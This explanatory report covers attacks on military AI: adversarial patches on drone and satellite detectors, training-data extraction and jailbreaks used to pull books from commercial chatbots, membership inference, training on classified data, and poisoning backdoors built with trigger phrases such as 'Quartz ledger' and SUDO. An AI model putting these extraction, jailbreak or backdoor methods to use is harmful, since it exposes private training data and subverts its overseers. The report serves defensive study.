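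The RAND researchers tried both. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of what appears to be the same trial. A drone followed a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers attacked versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detection model, that they had adapted with satellite images, photographs from aircraft or drone pictures of a Humvee. They designed each patch with full knowledge of the model it was meant to fool.

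The patches worked in tests on a computer. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1, combining how many objects it found and how accurately it outlined them. The model adapted with aircraft photographs scored 0.45 on clean pictures and 0.00 with the larger trained patch. A patch of random colours, which also covers part of the picture, lowered the score only to 0.27. The Humvee model scored 0.71 on clean pictures, 0.71 with the random patch and 0.02 with the trained one. The satellite model scored only 0.05 on clean pictures, so its results mean little.

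For the outdoor test, the researchers printed patches up to four feet (1.2 metres) square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The patches were meant to produce false detections inside their own area and hide the objects around them, but Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which this happened. Zhang and colleagues describe a weaker effect at a height of about 100 feet, where the models took the Jeep for two objects in the example frames. At greater heights the camera could not resolve the pattern. The two accounts seem to apply different standards of success, but neither reports that the patches hid the Jeep.

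The researchers then looked for the cause. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false detections, so the printing had not ruined them. The patches also worked when the researchers pasted them into the desert footage by computer, so the desert was not the problem. They suspected that the patches were too small. On the computer, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed its effect. One pixel in the satellite pictures covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square with sides of 48 metres, and the researchers had printed it about 40 times smaller.

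This makes the trial less favourable to the attacker than "full knowledge of the model" suggests. Only one of the patches was trained with random changes of size, between half and double, which is far less than a factor of 40, and it did no better than the rest. The researchers did not use random rotation or brightness, although their software offered the option. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits, including a small computing budget and a single method of attack. They conclude that such attacks are harder to put into practice than some earlier work suggested. They also suspect that even a much better-funded attacker would struggle to make patches work in a wide range of conditions, but the trial gives much weaker support for this.

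Zhang and colleagues had other reasons for judging most hiding attacks impractical. An army can't choose the angle from which enemy aircraft will observe it. Surveillance aircraft may also fly at 25,000 feet and observe targets 250 kilometres away, compared with a few hundred metres in the desert. They estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field at such distances, so it could only protect something that stays in one place. A patch also has to be better than ordinary camouflage, which armies already know how to use. Camouflage requires no knowledge of the enemy's software and may fool human analysts as well. The researchers did not compare the two in the field, so this last argument rests on judgement.

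### What a 2026 field test found

Woo and Lee tested patches on a computer and then outdoors. They used them against YOLOv3, a fast and fairly old detection model that they had adapted to recognise cars from above. Like the RAND researchers, they assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. They tried three arrangements: one patch on the car's roof, three long strips on the ground around the car, and two strips on either side of it.

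The strips around the car did best on the computer, where they reduced the objectness score, a measure of the model's confidence, by an average of 85.51 per cent. Outdoors the roof patch worked better, which Woo and Lee attribute to it being consistently visible. It reduced the score to between about a fifth and a third of its normal value (a ratio of 0.197 to 0.343). Training the patches with simulated weather did not necessarily help.

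These figures don't measure how often the model missed the car. A detection program reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the user. If the model normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9, the patch would lower it to between 0.18 and 0.31. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car every time, while one with a threshold of 0.25 would sometimes find it but would also raise more false alarms.

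Even so, the test is evidence that printed patches can work against aerial cameras. The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres, slightly smaller than the largest one in the desert, so the better result wasn't due to a larger print. Woo and Lee trained their patches with random changes in size, angle, brightness and contrast. They also used a different detection model and different surroundings, so the test can't show which of these made the difference.

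*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still cites the RAND study to argue that academic attacks may fail in real situations. Woo and Lee's result weakens that argument for cars under a camera close enough to see the patch clearly. It has little bearing on RAND's argument about aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, which is based on geometry and doesn't rely on the Jeep.

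### Where the figure of 3.3 seconds comes from

The RAND study's most widely repeated figure appears in *Adversarial AI* (Hinton, 2023), an article by a British Army officer. Hinton reports that an experiment "found" that models could identify a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds even if its camouflage paint contained adversarial patches.

Nobody observed this. The RAND researchers did not paint a vehicle in this way, and considered it infeasible for a moving vehicle to carry a large enough patch. They calculated what would happen if it were possible and the attack worked 99 per cent of the time. Video usually runs at about 30 frames a second, and the model would recognise the vehicle in one frame out of 100, so the average time between detections would be

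$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 30} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds.}$$

A method that hides a vehicle in 99 per cent of single pictures works poorly against video. The vehicle is still detected in about one frame in 100, which Zhang and colleagues thought was often enough for a good tracking program to follow it. If frames are independent, the probability that the vehicle stays hidden for $n$ frames in a row is $0.99^n$, which falls to about 5 per cent after 300 frames, or ten seconds.

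The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, according to a note in the study. This is doubtful, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, and a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next. Five minutes of video contain 9,000 frames. If the patch fails in 90 of them, those might all fall within three seconds when the drone is at a bad angle for the patch, and the vehicle could stay hidden the rest of the time. The average failure rate would be the same as if the failures were spread out, but the tracking program would get positions for only those three seconds instead of throughout the video.

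The argument also applies only to video. If a satellite takes one photograph of an airfield, the model has a single chance to detect an aircraft, and a patch that works 99 per cent of the time would usually hide it. Parked aircraft are also the kind of stationary, valuable target for which Zhang and colleagues thought a large patch feasible.

### Radar and radio

In the RAND study's scenario, an American force searches for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and equipment that intercepts radio messages. AI programs analyse the data from each.

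Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio pulses that a moving aircraft or satellite sends out and receives back. It works at night and through vegetation. Ink does not affect the image, but a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends the pulses straight back, appears as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues simulated a reflector one foot wide and added it to radar images of military vehicles. Without reflectors, their detection model scored 57 per cent on a measure similar to the one in the desert trial. The score fell to 32 per cent with reflectors on the vehicles but stayed at 57 when they were scattered at random.

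They then retrained the model on images with reflectors, and its score recovered to 56 per cent. The enemy may also recognise a reflector as a man-made object and use a camera to inspect the spot. The researchers thought transmitters that add false signals to the radar image were more promising for the attacker, but these exploit how radar works and can fool people too. They concluded that AI adds no new practical weakness to radar, apart from attacks on the image files. That conclusion rests on simulated reflectors and limited public radar data.

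The radio test used a program that identifies speakers by their voices. It recognised 82 per cent of Mandarin speakers in clean recordings. An adversarial attack, which adds noise that listeners can't hear, reduced the success rate to 70 per cent. Of three crude ways of spoiling a recording, lowering the volume reduced the rate to 75 per cent, adding ordinary static to 56 and lowering the sampling rate to 32. Reducing the sampling rate by only a tenth was enough to seriously impair recognition, and listeners did not notice the change.

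The comparison is unfair to the adversarial attack, because its inventors designed it for programs that turn speech into text. It worked very well on such a program, which transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". The attack stopped working when the researchers played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. However, they noted that newer attacks had succeeded over the air in laboratories without knowledge of the model, and they considered audio attacks closer to practical use than patches.

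### Combining the sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, which means combining the results of several sensors, because a printed patch does not affect a radar image and a reflector does not affect a radio intercept. Hoffman similarly recommends combining learned malware detectors with other kinds of detector.

How much it helps to use several sensors depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera and two other sensors each normally miss a vehicle 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and that a patch makes the camera miss it 99 per cent of the time. If the system raises an alert when any one sensor detects something, it misses the vehicle only when all three do, in $0.99 \times 0.2 \times 0.2$ or about 4 per cent of cases. If it requires detections from two of the three sensors, the patch lowers its success rate from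 about 90 to 64 per cent. However, the first rule produces more false alarms, and an enemy can add to them with decoys until the analysts stop paying attention.

Sensors can also fail together without any attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite the accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A majority vote among the sensor systems might not have saved her, because two of the three failed to recognise her correctly.

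The researchers conclude that a military system should keep a running record of every object it has seen and match new detections to that record, even if the label has changed. They also suggest running each image through models at several sizes, because the desert patches were sensitive to scale. A patch would then have to work at every size, and if it worked at only some, the disagreement could prompt a person to look.

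Once defenders discover a patch, they can photograph it and retrain the model to detect objects despite it, so each design may work only once. But a successful hiding attack produces no alert, and the defenders may not learn about it for a long time. To shorten that delay, Zhang and colleagues also want staff who watch for patterns of failure, and they want the department to follow the research and reproduce new attacks itself. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce published attacks, some did not work, and they suspected that researchers had reported only their best examples.

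### The tyres on Russian bombers

Russia may already have used a much simpler method. Satellite images from August 2023 show a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid over its wings and fuselage. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, later reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya air base in the Arctic.

Russia has not given a reason for the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, so Western analysts had to guess. The military news site The War Zone suggested early on that the tyres might break up the aircraft's heat outline and so confuse cruise missiles that match sensor images against stored pictures of the target, but it noted that their effect was unknown. Others thought that the tyres might give some physical protection against drones. A Russian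 Telegram channel published a photograph of an Su-34 fighter covered in tyres but did not explain them, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*.

The best-known statement comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. At CSIS's September 2024 round table, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings, which she called a "sort of classic unclassified example". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as official confirmation of its theory.

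Her words support a weaker claim. In the remarks quoted there, she talked about the effect of tyres on computer vision in general. She did not name a model, give a detection rate or say how she knew what Russia intended. She may have known of tests that she could not discuss, but no published measurement backs the claim. Tyres could also confuse a missile that matches heat images without confusing a neural network that looks for aircraft in photographs, or the reverse. In *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*, Oleniak reports the view that the heat signature matters more than the visible picture, and gives the Storm Shadow cruise missile as an example.

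The fighting hasn't settled whether tyres defeat image matching either. SlashGear reports that the tyres did not help during Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, but attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the attack. An attack that doesn't depend on image matching can't show whether tyres would defeat image matching.

If the tyres do work, they work as ordinary camouflage, by making the aircraft look different from the images used to train an enemy model or stored in a missile. Using them requires no knowledge of the model's weights. This fits the RAND researchers' expectation that an opponent would turn to cheap, conventional methods before adversarial patches. Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably as decoys, a kind of deception that the RAND study left out.

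Moore used the tyres to argue that the people who use a model should be able to label new pictures and retrain it themselves as soon as they notice that the enemy has changed something. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

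## Language models that give away the records they were trained on

When soldiers retrain a model on their own pictures or reports, as Moore wanted, some of that material can end up in the model's weights. Anyone who can query the model may then be able to recover parts of the material without opening the original files. Most of the public evidence for this comes from commercial chatbots.

### How researchers got training data out of ChatGPT

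In July 2023 researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They had started with the usual method, giving a model a few words from the web and letting it continue. This works on models that only continue text, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further, to hold conversations and decline certain requests. With the usual method, only 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's output belonged to copied passages, so it seemed to leak less than any other model they tested.

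They then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. After a few hundred repetitions, it began producing other text, much of it nonsense but some copied word for word from the training data. Copied text appeared about 150 times as often as before.

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the model's output with nine terabytes of public web text they had collected. They counted a passage as copied only when at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row matched, which is about 37 English words. With 200 dollars' worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

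The passages included poems, program code and one person's email signature with contact details. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9 per cent contained personal information that also appeared in the web collection. When an output seemed to contain such information, it was genuine 85.8 per cent of the time. The true amount of copying was probably higher, because the collection lacked some of ChatGPT's training data. When the researchers checked 494 outputs with a search engine, they found copied text in 150 of them, compared with only 70 when they used the collection.

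The researchers estimated that an attacker with more money could recover about a gigabyte of ChatGPT's training text. That figure assumes that the amount recovered would grow with the number of queries as it did for GPT-Neo, a smaller public model they had queried far more.

The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. OpenAI worked with them to mitigate the flaw, but blocking one kind of request does not remove the memorised text from the model's weights.

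The standard test would have missed most of the memorised text. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave ChatGPT the beginning of each and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens. It did so in only 3.5 per cent of cases, although it had already produced every one of these passages in full. A closely related OpenAI model with less training in conversation succeeded in 75 per cent. The extra training had made the memorised text harder to extract.

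### Why models memorise

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability that it will produce a passage $y$ of $\ell$ tokens after a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the whole passage has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, which is too low for anyone to see it by chance. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce the whole passage about 60 per cent of the time. Training reduces a loss equal to the negative logarithm of this kind of product, so it pushes up the probability of every passage in the data.

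For most text, training can reduce the loss by capturing general patterns such as grammar. No pattern predicts a person's telephone number, so the loss on it falls only if the weights store the number itself. Larger models have more room for such details, and each time a passage recurs in the data, training adjusts the weights again to make that passage more likely.

Experiments fit this explanation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which memorisation rose with both model size and the number of times text was repeated in training. It also cites a study of multilingual models that found more memorisation in languages with less training text than in similar languages with more. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's LLaMA model, one with about nine times as many weights as the other. Copied passages made up 0.29 per cent of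 the smaller model's output and 0.79 per cent of the larger model's.

Models memorise only part of their data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 10 per cent of training sequences. Developers can remove duplicates before training, but this helped only slightly in the models that Nasr and colleagues tested, perhaps because the developers had compared whole documents and missed repeated passages within them.

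### Whole books from the chatbots of 2025

Two years after the ChatGPT attack, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover entire books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. Prompts that get round a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks.

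The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. Only near-exact passages of at least 100 words count.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and report the best run, so the table does not rank the models by safety. They also chose mostly books that another model had already memorised heavily, yet most of their experiments recovered at most 10 per cent of the text. A famous novel is close to the worst case for memorisation because it is copied and quoted so widely online.

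Ahmed and colleagues informed the four companies on 9 September 2025. When the 90 days ran out in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. By then, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of data) could make models reproduce up to 85 or 90 per cent of a book that was not in the new data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the counting method is invalid. It treats any five-word match as memorised, while researchers normally require about 37 words. For a book cut into 300 excerpts, the method produces 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book, so many short phrases will match by accident. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of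 the passages, which could give away the wording.

Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real. Cooper considers it well established that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier, and cites an experiment in which a fine-tuned ChatGPT produced pieces of New York Times articles. Any organisation that lets its staff fine-tune a shared model therefore risks exposing memorised text, because fine-tuning can undo the training that kept such text out of the answers. Cooper also took part in the ChatGPT study and the book extractions, so these results come from overlapping teams.

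The argument about short matches has a measurable answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare passages from the training data with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after training ended. For each suspected passage $s$ they calculate

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

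where $N$ is the number of unseen passages and the score measures how readily the model produces a passage. With 999 unseen passages, a suspect that beats them all gets $\hat{p} = 0.001$. Researchers who claim memorisation only at or below this value will be wrong about at most one unseen passage in a thousand, on average.

The researchers tested whether OLMo 2, a public model, could reproduce the next ten tokens of a passage. It did so for 7.54 per cent of training passages and 1.84 per cent of unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copying occurred because the text was predictable.

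The same comparison can also reveal memorised text that an attacker could never extract by querying the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probability as low as $10^{-27}$ for 50 tokens was enough to show that the model had memorised a passage from a book. An attacker who steals the weights file and already suspects the wording of such a passage could calculate its probability and confirm the suspicion.

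### Text in the weights and text in the prompt

An attacker can use extraction to get training text he did not have, whereas membership inference only lets him find out whether a record he already holds was in the training data. That can still be damaging, for example if it shows that a captured report is genuine. Model extraction is a different attack, which aims to copy the model itself.

A chatbot can also leak documents that it wasn't trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, which the model uses to answer. If a confidential report appears in the answer, the leak happened because the search program gave the model a document this user should not have seen, not because the model had memorised it. The organisation can fix that by correcting the permissions. An attacker who plants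 instructions in the collection can also hijack the assistant to send data out.

### Membership inference as a likelihood-ratio test

In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker measures the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is low. This mostly finds records that are easy to predict. A standard form letter has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, while a garbled transcript can have a high loss even if it was.

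Better attacks ask how surprising the loss would be for this particular record in each case. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design, some on data that include the record $x$ and some on data that don't. He then has two collections of losses and can estimate the probability density of any loss $s$ under each assumption. For the loss $s$ that the target model shows, he calculates

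$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(s \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

and declares $x$ a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold. If he knew both densities exactly, no other test based on the loss could find more members at the same rate of false alarms, which is a classical result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Take an invented example. Reference models that include a patient's record have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those without it have an average of 2.6. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The hospital's model has a loss of 2.1. The ratio is then

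$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(2.1-2.0)^2/0.08}}{e^{-(2.1-2.6)^2/0.08}} = e^{3} \approx 20,$$

so the observed loss is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data. Whether the attacker should believe it depends on how many candidates he started with.

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data. One attack correctly flags 60 per cent of those 1,000 but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. That gives 600 correct results and 19,800 false ones, so about 97 per cent of the flagged records were never in the training data. A second attack correctly flags only 5 per cent of the training records but wrongly flags just 0.01 per cent of the rest, which gives 50 correct results and about ten false ones. The second attack exposes far fewer people, but about 83 per cent of its results are correct, which is reliable enough for the attacker to act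 on.

Researchers therefore judge these attacks by the true-positive rate (the share of members found) at a very low false-positive rate. The more common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC averages over all false-positive rates, including those too high for any attacker to use the result.

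### Strong attacks on larger language models

Until 2025 nobody knew how well such attacks worked on large language models, because training even one reference model takes a lot of computing power. Researchers instead used attacks that don't need reference models, and these often did little better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared texts from before and after the end of the model's training. An attack can tell those apart by their topics and wording, without detecting whether a text was in the training data.

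In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a computationally demanding form of the attack. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion weights, on up to 50 million web texts each, and used 128 reference models per attack. They call these models "moderately" large, but even the largest is far smaller than current commercial models.

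On models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data, the likelihood-ratio test clearly beat guessing, but its best AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights. On the largest model, its AUC was only 0.553. An attacker without reference models will probably do worse.

Training for more passes over the same data raised the attack's AUC. For one model, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. But in these experiments the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates did not rise with AUC, and sometimes fell, so by this stricter measure the attacker gained less than the rise in AUC implies.

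The test was also close to random guessing for many of the records in the training data, and its result for a record could change if the developer trained the same model on the same texts in a different order. Long texts and texts used late in training were easier to identify.

The attack was most accurate on the records it scored highest. Of the top 1,000, 713 were members of the training set. Guessing would have found about 500, because half of the candidates were members. Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract these 713 texts but could not recover any with a reasonable chance of success. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance. A developer who tests whether attackers can identify training records therefore learns little about whether they can extract them, and vice versa.

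### Differential privacy and what it costs

Developers can limit both kinds of leak with differential privacy, one of the few countermeasures in machine learning that come with a mathematical proof. The idea is to add enough randomness to training that no single record can change the result by much. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

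$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the closer the two probabilities must be. The second number, $\delta$, allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and developers keep it close to zero.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let $D$ contain the record in question and $D'$ lack it, and let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker says "member". The probability on the left is then his true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability on the right is his false-positive rate (FPR), so

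$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

This guarantee holds against every attack, including attacks not yet invented, and even when the attacker has the model's weights. Its strength depends on $\varepsilon$. The table shows the limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent with $\delta$ near zero.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
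| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit (the bound comes to 298%) |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who wrongly identifies 10 in every 10,000 other records as training records can correctly identify at most 27 in every 10,000 training records. At $\varepsilon = 8$ and the same error rate, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the attacker at all. A model trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ may still resist every attack researchers have tried on it, but ChatGPT once looked safe on the same kind of evidence.

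The price is accuracy. In the usual method, the training algorithm calculates each record's gradient separately, shortens it if its length exceeds a limit $C$, averages the gradients of a batch of $B$ records and adds random noise to the result. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma C / B$ on each of $d$ weights, the noise as a whole has a length of about

$$\frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{B},$$

while the useful average can't be longer than $C$. For a model with a billion weights, a batch of 1,000 records and $\sigma = 1$, the noise is about 32 times as long as the longest possible signal. Much of it cancels out over thousands of steps, and developers can use larger batches or train only a small part of the weights. They still end up with a less accurate model, or need far more data and computing time for the same accuracy.

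Differential privacy affects rare information most, because the noise it adds is likely to obscure a pattern that appears in only a few records. This is a serious problem for an intelligence service that wants its model to learn what one particular report contains, since differential privacy is designed to prevent that.

The guarantee also covers one record at a time. If 50 reports mention the same agent, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that person is up to 50 times the $\varepsilon$ for a single report. A training run with an excellent $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per report then guarantees only $\varepsilon = 5$ for the agent.

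### What is known about training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data. Until then, models in classified systems had only read such data to answer questions, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The companies would train copies of their models in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The official said the department would first try the method on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

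Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* added the caution "if true", and the only source for the plan is still that one unnamed official. Later reports confirm that the armed forces use commercial models, but not that they plan to train models. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports agreements in May that let systems from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX into classified networks. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security tests.

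In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the models on GenAI.mil, the military's own platform, as "government-tuned". That term can mean anything from special instructions to further training, and the platform handles only unclassified work. By early October, no public report seems to have confirmed that anyone had begun training a large language model on classified data.

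### Why access rights stop at the weights

A classified document carries a label, and a computer checks the label against the reader's clearance before it opens the file. Training has no equivalent. For each document $x$, the training algorithm makes a small change to the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_{\theta} L(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The step changes most of the weights at once, and the next document changes them again. After a million documents, no part of the file corresponds to a single document, so there is nothing to attach a label to. The model also uses the same weights to answer every user.

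Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the think tank CSIS, warned that a model might reveal an agent's name to people in the armed forces who lack the necessary clearance, according to the Greek site myportal.gr in *Πεντάγωνο* ("Pentagon", 2026). Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* reports the same risk but describes a public leak as unlikely because the systems have no internet connection. That isolation protects against outsiders, but insiders already have accounts and can query the model for months without opening any file they aren't authorised to see.

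The safest policy is to classify the model at the level of the most secret document in its training data and admit only people with clearance for all of that data. That would exclude many of the people the Pentagon wants to help. The Pentagon could also train a separate model for each group of users, but with ten independent categories of restricted material, it could need up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ models, one for each combination of access rights. Filters on the answers would be cheaper, but Ahmed and colleagues got past safeguards of this kind, in two cases simply by asking.

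Retrieval avoids the problem because the documents stay outside the model's weights and keep their labels. Brian Raymond, whose company Unstructured works in this field, told The News International (*Can AI protect classified data?*, 2026) that retrieval preserves strict access controls, since analysts can look up only what their job allows. He has an interest in making this claim, but it is technically sound as long as the search program uses the access rights of the person asking. If the program uses its own account with access to every document, any user can read them all. An organisation can also withdraw a document from a retrieval system by deleting it, whereas reliably removing it from a model requires retraining the model without it.

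Retrieval also makes it easier to change suppliers. Vincent reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others by September, and that the official in charge, Emil Michael, wants several models in use because the leading one changes so often. Each new model can use the same document collection immediately. If the Pentagon trained models on the documents instead, it would have to repeat the training for every model it adopted and keep each new set of weights secret.

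The case for training is that a model can combine what it has learned from thousands of reports, while a search program supplies only a few documents at a time. According to The News International, Emily Harding of CSIS calls the choice a Catch-22 because too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less useful.

It is uncertain how much a model trained on intelligence reports would leak. Most such reports should be much harder to extract than a Harry Potter novel, because they don't circulate on the internet in thousands of copies. But a military collection is small by comparison, which tempts developers to train on it several times, and the names that matter may occur in many reports. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies a closer parallel, bots that developers fine-tune on records of past conversations. The insider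 would have no collection of web text to check a name against. But about six in seven of the apparent personal details that ChatGPT produced were genuine, and an insider might accept that level of accuracy.

Retrieval has its own weakness because it depends on correct labels. On 7 October the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If a model sets a document's label too low, every permission check will succeed and the search program will deliver the document to people who should not have it.

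## Poisoned training data and tampered model files

Much of the text that developers use to train language models comes from the open web, where anyone, including an attacker, can publish. Other organisations download the finished models and the software that runs them, and have to trust everyone who worked on either.

### How a model learns a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains backdoors with a small language model fine-tuned to answer simple questions. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima. The researchers poisoned a fraction of the training examples by putting a trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger", in front of the question and replacing the correct answer with the user's suggestion. The trained model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but if the question starts with "Quartz ledger",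 it agrees that the capital is Quito. The behaviour that the trigger switches on is called the payload.

The model learns this in the same way as everything else. Training looks for weights that make the total loss small on the clean and the poisoned examples together:

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{clean}} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{poisoned}} L\big(f_{\theta}(\tau + x_j),\, y'_j\big)$$

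Here $\tau + x_j$ is an input with the trigger $\tau$ in front, and $y'_j$ is the answer the attacker wants. A model that ignored the trigger would have a high loss on the second sum, and a model that always agreed with the user would have a high loss on the first. The loss is low on both only if the model gives the attacker's answers when the trigger is present and not otherwise.

The backdoor in this example works almost every time the trigger appears, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88 per cent. A normal accuracy test measures only accuracy on ordinary questions. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in ten million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing it, and a single wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 of a percentage point. Testers also can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000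 tokens allows $10^{15}$ triggers of just three tokens.

### What 250 documents did to 13 billion weights

The largest experiment on poisoned web text came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per weight, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained a model three times for each of the 24 combinations, making 72 models in total.

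A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text. The trigger followed, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then a long run of random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which for an output of $\ell$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})\Big),$$

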